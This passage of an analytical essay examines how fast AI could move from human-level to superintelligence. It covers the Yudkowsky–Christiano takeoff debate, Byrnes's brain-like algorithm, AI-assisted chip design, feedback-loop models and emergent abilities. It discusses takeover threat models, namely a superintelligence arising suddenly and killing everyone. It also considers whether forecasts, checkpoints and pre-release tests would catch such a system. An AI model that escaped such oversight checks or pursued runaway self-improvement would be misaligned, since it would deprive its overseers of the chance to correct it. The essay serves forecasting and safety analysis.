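A machine's uneven skills could cause smaller jumps. By the time a self-driving car is good enough at everything to replace a human driver, it may be far better than people at noticing cyclists, so cyclists' safety could improve abruptly. People can often get such benefits earlier by combining their own skills with a machine's, as drivers do when they use satellite navigation. But AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't work for every skill. For example, a human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer that can't yet drive safely.

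### Why copying only enlarges a jump

Once a model is trained, its developer can run many copies of it at once. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as generating text does. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the same compute could generate about 4.2 trillion. If the training took 90 days, the same chips could run about 54,000 copies for the next 90 days, each writing ten tokens per second. This estimate ignores the memory limits that slow down real systems. If the model were the first to match a human researcher, its owner would go from having no artificial researchers to having tens of thousands almost immediately.

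But the previous model could also run in tens of thousands of copies, and it was only slightly worse. AI Impacts compares this to a new audio player. Its maker can copy it to millions of computers in a day, but each copy replaces a player that was nearly as good. If copying alone caused jumps, nearly every new piece of software would cause one. AI Impacts concludes that copying can amplify a jump that something else started, but finds it hard to see how copying could start one.

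A hardware overhang works the same way. Spare chips make the first version of a new algorithm stronger and let more copies of it run, but only if the algorithm is a large step beyond the ones already in use.

### The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on an essay about takeoff speeds by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, and the two then argued about it in an online chat. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is one of the fullest records of this disagreement, which was about what would happen before a superintelligence arrived. Both agreed that a superintelligence would change the world very quickly.

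Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the usual 3 or 4 percent. He expected AI to become gradually more useful in one field after another, with trillions of dollars of investment. At some point AI would double the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Even at this extreme speed, each system would follow a slightly weaker one that did nearly the same thing. If one system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, he argued, a system from years earlier could have done it in a month.

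Yudkowsky expected the world economy to grow at about its usual rate until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, however useful it was. He expected the superintelligence to be a strange prototype, far ahead of any commercial product. He accepted that it would have predecessors, but thought one with 95 percent of the technology might have almost none of the effect. Similarly, the first nuclear reactor was nearly complete an hour before its chain reaction started, but it produced practically no power.

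He used the reactor's multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, to explain how the jump could be sudden. If a reactor starts with a thousand fissions and the factor is 0.999, the reaction has died out after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, only 0.2 percent higher, the 10,000th generation alone has about 22 million fissions. If an AI's ability to improve itself has a similar threshold, an AI that is mediocre at it might exist only a month, or even an hour, before one that is great at it.

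Christiano and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from human evolution. Christiano made much the same point as AI Impacts, that evolution wasn't selecting apes for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make AI useful. Yudkowsky thought this missed what the example shows about intelligence itself. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, he argued, but humans became able to do a vast range of new things. He concluded that a small change can greatly expand what a mind can do, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers could find such a change too.

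Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Yudkowsky thought it showed that a system with few new ideas can break the trend in performance. Christiano attributed the jump to a large laboratory entering a field that had mostly belonged to individual programmers. He thought the jump amounted to only a few years of progress, and that nobody could repeat it in a field where companies had already invested trillions. Yudkowsky answered that total investment matters less than whether anyone is investing in the right place. His example was the Wright brothers' plane, which cost very little compared with what the world was spending on transportation.

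In a brief discussion of chips with Christiano, Yudkowsky granted that it is hard for a company to get transistors 50 percent better than TSMC's. But he thought Google's specialized AI chips had been a significant jump over graphics processors, and that a special chip for one crucial use could cause a jump while everything else progressed smoothly. Christiano thought Google's chips were about as good as graphics processors, or slightly worse.

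Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky claimed events had proved him right without having said beforehand what he expected. Yudkowsky complained that nobody who expected a smooth takeoff would describe a specific AI that could double the world economy in four years but could not build something much stronger.

Since 2021, AI investment has risen enormously, as Christiano expected. This is some evidence for his view, but both men expected AI to improve before the decisive step, so progress so far can't settle what will happen then. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2025 that the investment should shift the odds toward a slower takeoff by about a factor of two. Someone who had thought a sudden takeoff 90 percent likely would still think it 82 percent likely. The world economy has not yet grown at anything close to 19 percent a year.

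### Byrnes's case for a new kind of AI

Greenblatt gave that estimate in a comment on an essay by Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like a brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argued that language models will never become superintelligent, and that superintelligence will come from a different kind of learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex. He predicted that almost everyone will consider this algorithm irrelevant until shortly before it succeeds.

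His central estimate is that getting from the new algorithm's first impressive result to superintelligence will take about 0 to 30 person-years of research. Ten researchers could do 30 person-years of work in three years. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. In calendar time, he expects the algorithm to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and he doesn't rule out that this could happen in a single training run.

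Byrnes thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, because the brain's design must fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. He concludes that an algorithm with these abilities exists and is short enough for researchers to find.

He also argues that the new algorithm would not spend long at a moderately useful stage. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human writing. A brain-like algorithm would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, did when it learned Go by playing against itself. For years, language models would be better at everything it could do, so few people would pay attention to it. By the time it did something new, most of the difficult research would be over. Its developers could then add the equivalent of more neurons, run it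 faster and copy it. He could not think of any remaining obstacle that would take years to overcome.

Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI would need about one gaming graphics card to run at human speed, and that the same card could also train it. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what GPT-4 needed. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this would be about 2 × 10²², which ten H100s at full speed could do in 23 days. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it.

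If Byrnes is right, superintelligence doesn't require a chip newer than the H100, which dates from 2022. A chip a hundred times faster would cut the training run from three weeks to six hours, but finding the algorithm would still be the difficult part, and Byrnes expects that to take "probably 5 to 25 years".

These conclusions depend on the claims that language models can't reach superintelligence and that the new algorithm would need so little compute, neither of which Byrnes defends at length in the essay. One of his reasons for the first claim, that imitation can't go beyond existing human knowledge, has become weaker since OpenAI reported that a model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can learn from its own attempts as well as from human writing. It is less clear whether this also works for the kind of task Byrnes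 had in mind, such as founding a company or running one for years.

In 2026 he replied to another objection, that language models became more efficient through a long series of small improvements and a new kind of AI would probably do the same. He considers this account of language models somewhat misleading. To the extent it is true, he thinks it is because language models depend on huge amounts of data and compute, and a brain-like algorithm would not.

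### Replies to Byrnes

Greenblatt's main reply was that a weaker version of the new AI would come first, and that researchers would combine it with language models and run it on large clusters. He expected somebody with a much bigger cluster to train a system that could do a large part of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. This is the earlier objection to a hardware overhang, applied to a particular algorithm.

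He also estimated how much more compute an AI needs to go from the level of a skilled person to well beyond the best person. He put that distance at 5.5 standard deviations, each equal to 15 points on an IQ scale. He thought AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much compute to cover it, since each tenfold increase added two to four standard deviations. He expected AI systems that match the best people to gain only about 1.2 per tenfold increase, so they would need nearly 40,000 times as much compute to cover the same distance.

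A God chip that increased compute a hundredfold would provide two tenfold increases at once. That would raise an AI's ability by four to eight standard deviations at the Go rate, but by only 2.4 at the slower rate. If general ability responded to compute as strongly as skill at Go did, the chip could take an AI from skilled to clearly superhuman in one step. At the slower rate, it would close less than half of that gap.

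Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that evolution works in small steps and keeps a change only if it helps right away, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they first appeared. If there are twenty such parts and researchers have to discover them one by one, they will have partial versions of the algorithm for years. Someone answered that researchers who copy a brain may not find the parts in the order they evolved. Engineers improved the steam engine step by step from cruder machines, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes replied that partial versions may well exist, but that nobody will be impressed by them as long as language models do better.

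One commenter doubted the hardware estimate because a brain has an enormous number of connections, and following them depends more on memory and communication than on arithmetic. The commenter said it would take about 5,000 modern GPUs to match a brain in this respect. That figure is weak evidence, since it came from a chatbot and the commenter hadn't checked it. But if it is roughly right, a small group with a few graphics cards could not build Byrnes's AI, and a chip with much better memory and communication would matter after all.

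Greenblatt personally estimated about a 3 percent chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He said this figure might rise a little if he gave more weight to people who disagreed with him. He also estimated about a 10 percent chance that, before AI can do all AI research by itself, there would be a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress.

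He equated two years of progress with a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra chips. That is a factor of 20 a year, so a chip a hundred times better would be worth about a year and a half of progress. By this measure, even a God chip would fall short of the surprise he gave a 10 percent chance.

### What Google DeepMind assumes

Google DeepMind has based its safety plans on the assumption that AI's abilities will probably not jump suddenly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, it concludes that abilities at particular tasks sometimes jump but general ability seldom does. It considers threshold effects the best argument for a jump in general ability, and expects them to be minor. Past scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and on single tests such as ARC-AGI-3 fit this view.

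DeepMind assumes there will be no large jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. A God chip would suddenly increase compute, so the assumption doesn't rule out a jump that a chip causes. A company that plans to test each model before it builds the next also has an interest in this assumption being true, because its plan fails if one model is vastly more capable than the last.

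DeepMind considers it plausible that using AI to do AI research will speed up further progress, leaving people very little time to react.

### How long the passage might take

*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) defines a hard takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, and a soft takeoff as one that lasts many months or years. By this definition, several forecasters who expect dramatic change don't expect a hard takeoff.

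| Forecaster | What the period covers | Expected length |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | From AI that is mediocre at improving itself to AI that is great at it | About a month, possibly an hour |
| Byrnes, 2025 | From a new kind of AI that seems irrelevant to superintelligence | Between almost nothing and two years |
| Christiano, 2021 | The time for AI's impact to double, once it matches that of people | About a year |
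| Greenblatt, 2025 | Takeoff, with several possible starting points | Six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade |
| Davidson, 2023 | From AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive work to AI that can do nearly all of it | Three years (median) |

The periods start and end at different points, so the lengths are only roughly comparable. The last row comes from a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the economics of AI. In it, effective compute grows about 10,000-fold over three years, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. A chip 100 times better would supply half of that growth on a logarithmic scale, so it might cut the three years to about one and a half if nothing else changed.

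*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, credits Davidson's model with showing how much time people might have to respond after human-level AI arrives. But it criticizes models based on compute for assuming, without demonstrating, that a machine with as much computing power as a brain will have general intelligence. It adds that better algorithms may matter more than hardware and are hard to forecast, especially when companies keep them secret. Compute-based models would therefore probably miss the sort of discovery Byrnes expects.

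*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how the supply of compute could affect when AGI and superintelligence arrive. It defines the headroom F as the compute available when AGI would otherwise arrive, divided by the compute AGI requires. Q is the compute superintelligence requires, divided by the compute AGI requires. If F is larger than Q, the hardware for superintelligence is already in place when AGI arrives, which is a hardware overhang. In one scenario, F is 2 and a compute shortage slows the move from AGI to superintelligence. In another, F is 0.75 and the shortage delays AGI as well. These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts.

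Nobody knows Q, but suppose it is 100 and F is 2. Available compute then has to grow fiftyfold between AGI and superintelligence. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate this would take about 3.3 years. If owners of existing chips replaced half of them with chips a hundred times as good, they would have the fiftyfold increase as soon as they finished installing the new chips. Better algorithms could also shorten the wait by reducing the compute that superintelligence requires.

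## AI systems that help design chips

Hardware could also improve a hundredfold without a single great invention, if AI systems designed better chips and those chips ran better AI systems. This is the hardware version of Good's intelligence explosion. Each step could be small, as long as it made the next one quicker. By the end of 2026 AI models had improved parts of several commercial chips, which provides some evidence of how strong this feedback is.

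### Software, chip technology and chip production

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it designs chips that compute more for the same money or power. In the chip production loop, it helps people make more chips.

| Loop | What one turn requires | Rough length of a turn |
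|---|---|---|
| Software | Finding an improvement and training a new model | Weeks to months |
| Chip technology | Designing a chip, making it and installing it | One to four years |
| Chip production | Building and equipping new factories | Several years |

Forethought, the research group that published the paper, expects AI to take over the software loop first and the chip production loop last, and the table follows that order. The lengths are rough estimates based on cases such as OpenAI's Jalapeño chip.

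Davidson and his coauthors distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion by the feedback loops each needs. A software explosion needs only better software, an "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion needs more factories as well. The loops reinforce one another, so adding the chip loop could produce an explosion even if the software loop were too weak by itself. The AI-technology explosion is closest to the God chip story, because chips improve very quickly while the factories stay roughly as they are.

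### When progress speeds itself up

In the series of ever shorter doublings that Hutter quoted from Yudkowsky, every doubling takes the same amount of research. In practice later doublings usually take more, because people make the easy improvements first. If each doubling of a chip's efficiency takes d times as much research as the previous one, but also makes research r times as fast, then each doubling takes d/r times as long as the last.

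If d is 1.5 and r is 2, the first doubling might take 24 months, the next 18 and the third 13.5, and the infinite series adds up to 96 months. If r is only 1.2, the doublings take 24, 30 and 37.5 months, so progress slows even though AI helps more each time. An explosion therefore requires r to be larger than d, meaning that AI's help must grow faster than the difficulty of the next doubling.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state this condition more generally for software. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that A doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the training compute. If the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay constant, A improves at a rate proportional to A^ε, and its percentage growth rate is proportional to

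A^(ε − 1).

The exponent ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when A rises by 1 percent. If ε is 1.5, doubling A makes the growth rate 41 percent higher. If ε is 0.5, doubling A makes it 29 percent lower, and the growth rate gradually falls toward zero.

In their basic model, ε has two parts:

ε = (effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of algorithms on AI's ability) × (effect of AI's ability on research).

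With invented values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, ε is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85, and growth slows. If AI's ability helped research twice as much, ε would be 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1, and growth would speed up without any more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for ability that goes to infinity in finite time. In these models, an explosion doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough or if some other input runs short, whereas I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow.

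Past estimates of the elasticity for semiconductors are well below one. Chips have kept improving steadily only because companies have put more and more effort into research. AI could supply that growing effort, but most of it might go into maintaining the past rate of improvement.

### OpenAI's work on AMD's chips

The best evidence about commercial chips is OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 about its work with AMD, a competitor of Nvidia. Engineers describe a digital circuit in code that specifies which values the circuit computes and stores in each clock cycle. Software then turns the code into an arrangement of transistors. Many versions of the code produce the same results, but some need fewer transistors or less power.

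OpenAI's model rewrote parts of the code for AMD's flagship graphics processor. It used tools from Synopsys, a company that makes chip-design software, to verify that each new version behaved exactly like the old one and to compare the two versions' power, performance and area. The rewrites improved these three measures by up to 14 percent over circuits AMD had already heavily optimized. OpenAI says this equals roughly a year of progress and took less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing. AMD also verified gains of less than 10 percent in important parts of its next flagship ordinary processor.

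Fourteen percent is the best result, and the average may be lower. A single percentage for power, performance and area also doesn't show whether the circuits mainly became smaller, faster or more efficient.

OpenAI had earlier used its models to help design its own Jalapeño chip, starting with the small model o3-mini in early 2025. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15 percent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The team estimates that the models' changes shrank the logic by about 13 percent in the vector unit, which handles many parallel calculations, and by 10 percent in the matrix unit. If the two units together filled half the chip, the whole chip would shrink by 5 to 7 percent. The changes worked in manufactured chips, which is stronger evidence than a simulated result.

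Both companies have reasons to praise the results. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?* quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, calling them "fantastic". OpenAI benefits if AMD does well, because an earlier supply agreement lets it acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10 percent of the company, if certain milestones are met. Some of these depend on AMD's share price, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake*. Still, AMD would have little reason to put the changes into a flagship chip unless its engineers thought they worked.

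### What 14 percent every five months adds up to

Suppose OpenAI's models could repeat their best result every five months. A year has 2.4 such periods, so the annual improvement would be

1.14^(12/5) ≈ 1.37.

The energy efficiency of leading AI machines already improves by 34% a year. Repeating OpenAI's best gain indefinitely would therefore do little more than match that trend.

This comparison favors AI in some ways. It assumes that the gain applies to the whole chip, that all of it goes into doing more work per watt, and that later rounds bring as large a gain as the first. The last assumption is doubtful because the rewritten circuit has to do the same job as the old one, and any job needs some minimum number of transistors.

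But the comparison also counts AI's improvements in place of ordinary progress, when manufacturers will keep improving transistors, memory and packaging. The 1.34 trend already includes what AMD's engineers gain from this sort of work. If they normally gain 14 percent a year, everything else contributes a factor of 1.34/1.14, or about 1.18. Speeding up only the circuit work would then give 1.18 × 1.37, or about 1.61 a year.

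| Effect of AI's circuit work | Efficiency growth per year | Years for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (the existing trend) | 1.34 | 16 |
| Replaces all other progress | 1.37 | 15 |
| Speeds up circuit work, while other progress continues | 1.61 | 10 |
| Adds its full gain to the existing trend | 1.84 | 8 |

The last row probably counts some progress twice. Even in that row, a hundredfold gain takes eight years and leaves chips about eight years ahead of the old trend, after many small steps that forecasters could follow. Faster progress would also bring designers to the limit of conventional chips sooner. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.61 a year, they would reach the estimated ceiling of 207 times the H100's efficiency in about 2035 instead of 2040, and better circuit design alone couldn't take them past it.

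### A chip designed in two weeks

Architect Labs, a Palo Alto start-up with about 18 employees, wants AI to do nearly the whole design. Its paper *Redwood* (2026) describes an AI accelerator for robots and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote a high-level specification. The company's AI system then wrote the circuit description, the tests, the formal proofs and the software in under two weeks. When the architects changed the specification, the system could check the new version and get it running in less than 48 hours.

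The analyst Jon Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". The prototype runs on an FPGA, a chip whose owner can change its circuits by loading a file. This proves that the logic works, but an FPGA is much slower than a chip made for one design. Redwood runs at 250 megahertz (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*). The company used measurements from the FPGA to predict that a Redwood chip manufactured by Samsung would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots.

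Nvidia's product will also improve before Redwood reaches customers. Buntz reports that a new Jetson is due in the first half of 2027 and should use 40 percent less power than the current version at the same performance, which means about 1.7 times as much work per watt. If Architect Labs measured the current version, Redwood's predicted advantage would fall from 3.4 times to about 2 times.

Architect Labs also ran Qwen, an openly available language model, on Redwood and used the model to help design the chip's next version. The company calls this an early step toward recursive self-improvement. It is literally a feedback loop, but Qwen could have given the same help running on an ordinary graphics processor. The loop would matter only if Redwood let the model do more design work than it can on existing chips.

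### The Frostbite processor

In November 2026, Architect Labs presented Frostbite, a general-purpose processor with an unusual architecture. The team chose the programs the processor should run well and the criteria for success. AI agents then read research papers, compared possible architectures, and developed its instruction set, compiler and circuits together.

Frostbite represents a program as a network in which connected pairs of nodes react with each other. The pairs that are ready to react never overlap, so the chip can process them all at once. An ordinary processor uses energy to work out which instructions it can safely run in parallel. Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* reports that fetching, decoding and issuing instructions used 27 percent of the energy in the comparison processor and 6 percent in Frostbite. But Frostbite used another 26 percent of its energy on the chip's internal network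 and distributing tasks.

*AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that Frostbite did on average 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple processor core of similar size across 25 test programs. The advantage was 6.02 times on the ten programs the agents had used to tune the design and 3.83 times on the other 15, which is the better guide to how Frostbite would handle new programs. Results on those 15 ranged from 1.15 times on a recursive calculation of Fibonacci numbers to 23 times on a two-dimensional convolution, an operation common in image processing.

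All these figures come from simulations of a 7-nanometer layout that nobody has manufactured. Architect Labs says it can't name the comparison processor for legal reasons, and it hasn't yet compared Frostbite with the more complex cores in ordinary computers. Frostbite is also not an AI accelerator, and the matrix units in those chips already avoid much of the overhead that Frostbite removes.

IT之家's *美国初创企业公布 AI 自研 CPU 架构 Frostbite，能效是传统处理器的 4.59 倍* describes how the agents worked. They tested ideas on a fast software model of the chip, about 200 times faster than a detailed simulation, then built the promising ones as circuits and measured their power use in simulation. They tried 58 changes and kept 37. The fast model's early power estimates were wrong by as much as 250 percent, and the agents corrected it against the detailed simulations until the error was below 5 percent.

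### Why the largest gains come from the weakest designs

A large percentage gain often means the original design had a lot of room for improvement. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), AI agents cut the energy use of a small matrix-multiplication circuit by 77.7 percent without slowing it. That is a 4.5-fold gain in efficiency, far more than the 14 percent at AMD. But the agents started with a circuit that no expert had optimized. AMD's engineers had presumably found most of the easy savings already, and the leading AI chips are more like AMD's circuits than like the unoptimized one.

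Few researchers have tested these methods on AI chips. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, gives two examples. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, simplified an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, and Design Conductor 2.0 designed an inference accelerator based on a research paper. The design took 80 hours, according to the title of the Design Conductor paper, which is listed in *CHIA* (2026). The survey describes AI design methods as largely untested on the arithmetic and memory systems of training and inference chips.

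Most AI-designed hardware has also never been used by a customer. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) reviews earlier systems that used language models to design circuits, and none of them had led to a chip in regular service. Some stopped at simulation and others at a demonstration chip. OpenAI and AMD have gone further, but people still designed most of their chips.

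### Why the factory does not speed up too

AI can make chip design much faster because a design is a kind of text, and a computer can check much of it within minutes or hours. An AI system can try thousands of versions, discard the failures and learn from the rest. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing AI agents finished a chip design from scratch in five weeks of evenings and weekends.

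After that, a factory has to build the chip one layer at a time, from the bottom up. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) gives tape-out cycles of three to four months for an older 12-nanometer process and six to nine months for a 3-nanometer one. Engineers then have to test the physical chips, since some faults appear only when a chip gets hot or has run for a long time.

Research on new materials is slower still. Frostbite's agents could correct their power model because a more accurate simulation was available. For a new kind of transistor or memory cell, the corrections have to come from physical samples. AI can suggest better samples, but somebody still has to make and measure them. A hundredfold leap would probably need new components of this kind, so AI speeds up the easier part of the work.

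The Jalapeño project took 42 months from its start to large-scale production, and about 16 of those months came before tape-out. If AI had cut those 16 months to two weeks, the project would still have taken about 26.5 months, making it only 1.6 times as fast. A company can release new chips more often by having several designs in the factory at once. But the loop is complete only when a better chip is running a better AI, and that would still take more than two years.

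*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* proposes using older processes to shorten the wait, so that a team using AI could try about two designs in the time its competitors need for one. It reports that moving from 12 to 3 nanometers improves performance on current kinds of AI models by at most 2.9 times, compared with the eight times that the classical version of Moore's law would predict. A specialized 12-nanometer chip can be 2.5 times as fast at inference as a general-purpose 7-nanometer one. The approach might work well for new kinds of specialized chip, but makers of AI accelerators have already achieved much of the improvement that comes from specialization.

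AI would also have to improve other parts of computing systems, not just the processors. AMD says the next gains in efficiency will depend on improving processors, memory, connections, software and whole racks together.

More money can help the chip production loop, but mostly by adding factories. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20 to $200 an hour. Such profits would draw trillions of dollars of investment into chip production. That money could pay for ten factories instead of one, but each would still take years to build and equip.

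### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the strength of the software loop, measuring AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents came out. If those gains compound, a model 5 points better than the last, which is about four months of ordinary progress, would make research about 1.5 times as productive (1.09⁵). Reaching the threshold would require making it about twice as productive (1.15⁵). They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

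Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Nine and 15 percent are close enough that a moderate error in either could reverse the conclusion. The basic model also holds training compute constant, so the estimate gives little indication of what better chips would add.

Better chips would add to the feedback from better software. Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs whose shortage could hold AI research back: human labor, data, and the compute for experiments, for training and for running the models. Chips provide the last three. Suppose ε is 0.85 for software alone, as in the earlier example, and better chips add another 0.2. The total would be 1.05, just above the threshold. But a new chip takes two years or more, and software can go through many rounds of improvement in that time, so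 the extra 0.2 would arrive late. A God chip that could go into production immediately would supply the compute without the wait. It would matter most if the software loop were already near its threshold and held back mainly by a lack of compute.

AI models are also quickly getting better at chip design. OpenAI had several of its models redesign two small open-source processors to execute more instructions per second, and gave a zero to any design that failed a check. With the same budget of about 112,000 tokens per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors, and GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. All the models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved an existing one. OpenAI says part of this advantage may come from leaving out features the test programs didn't need. The test also allowed designs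 up to 16 times as large as the original, which commercial chipmakers would rarely accept.

These scores show that newer models are better designers, but not whether models improve faster than chips become harder to improve. A more informative test would be to have a stronger model work on AMD circuits that an earlier model has already improved. If it finds another 14 percent, the gains are keeping up with the difficulty. If it finds only 3 or 4 percent, the first gain was mostly a one-time improvement.

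## Whether the decisive step could come by accident

In the popular story, superintelligence arrives before anyone meant to build it. That could happen in three ways:

- Somebody discovers the device or material behind the chip by luck.
- A developer wants something modest, such as a cheaper chatbot, and the system turns out to be superintelligent.
- A developer is trying to build superintelligence but doesn't expect it from this particular training run.

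### A lucky discovery

Scientists often discover things by accident, and one such discovery was important to the chip industry. In 1940 Russell Ohl, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, was testing a cracked piece of silicon when he noticed that light made it produce a current. Two regions with different impurities happened to meet inside it. Engineers call this kind of boundary a p–n junction, and they later used such junctions to build transistors. But getting from Ohl's discovery to a computer processor on a chip took three decades of deliberate work. Bell Laboratories made its first transistor in 1947, and the first commercial single-chip processor went on sale in 1971. The record-breaking superconductors of the 1980s have still not led to a mainstream processor.

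A material discovered by luck today would still need years of development, like any new component, and its makers would know how good it was long before they had a data center full of it. Luck could determine when that work starts, but people would have to develop the chip deliberately. A lucky discovery in software would leave much less time between discovery and use, because a programmer can try a new training method on existing chips the same afternoon.

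### A modest project that overshoots

Suppose a laboratory with God chips wants only a cheaper version of last year's model. Repeating last year's training run might take 22 hours instead of 90 days, but it will produce roughly the same model. To get a much more capable one, somebody has to choose a larger model, more data or longer training.

Reinforcement learning is the most likely exception, because a model keeps practicing for as long as the developer lets it. If the staff leave a model to practice programming for ten hours overnight, as usual, chips a hundred times as fast would give it about six weeks' worth of practice. By morning the model might program much better than the staff had planned for, even though nobody had decided to run a large experiment. But large training runs already last weeks or months, so six weeks' worth of practice wouldn't by itself take the model far beyond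 what developers have seen.

For superintelligence to go unnoticed, several ordinary checks would have to fail. Developers usually train smaller models first and use them to forecast the large one. They save copies of the large model during training and can test each copy, and they test the finished model before releasing it. A God chip could weaken some of these checks. A laboratory that suddenly had a hundred times the compute might skip the intermediate sizes, and a training run that lasted a day would be over before anyone had studied the saved copies. But with such a short run, the developer could easily pause training to test them.

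### How well developers predict abilities

Developers can forecast a model's average score much better than its score on a single task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a study in which Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. In another study, Owen found errors of up to 20 points when forecasting scores on broad tests across a tenfold increase in compute. A God chip would require a forecast across a hundredfold increase.

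*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined Gadre's data on 46 tasks, one at a time. Only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly enough to predict. As models got better at predicting text, scores on the rest jumped, fell, rose before falling, or followed no clear trend. Small changes in the setup also affected the trend. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but improved smoothly in another team's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

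The best scores developers can get from a given amount of training compute may be easier to predict. For *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores from thousands of models. For each of six tests, they drew a curve showing the score that 98 percent of models with a given training compute should fall below. On four of the tests, 96 to 100 percent of the next period's models fell below the curve drawn from the previous period's.

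That standard is looser than it sounds, because a curve too high for any model to reach would also count as within two points. But a second measure, which penalizes curves that are too high, was also stable. In advanced mathematics, though, newer models kept rising above the old curve. Zhang and colleagues also checked their curves only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so the results are of little use for predicting what a run a hundred times larger would produce.

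A superintelligence by definition surpasses humans in virtually all fields, and developers forecast overall ability better than they forecast individual skills. An unforeseen superintelligence therefore seems less likely than an unforeseen skill. The main weakness in this argument is that one unforeseen skill, AI research, could quickly lead to the other skills.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

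Researchers began arguing about sudden new abilities in 2022. That year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Under this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If an answer counts only when every token is right, steady progress on single tokens can look like a breakthrough, as with the puzzle that takes 20 correct moves in a row. A score that counts correct tokens would rise smoothly.

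Critics answered that a smooth score can improve even when a model has learned nothing useful. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this point about the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100 percent on the first option scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that puts 25 percent on every option scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, half as much, but knows no more about the questions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still show jumps after a change of metric.

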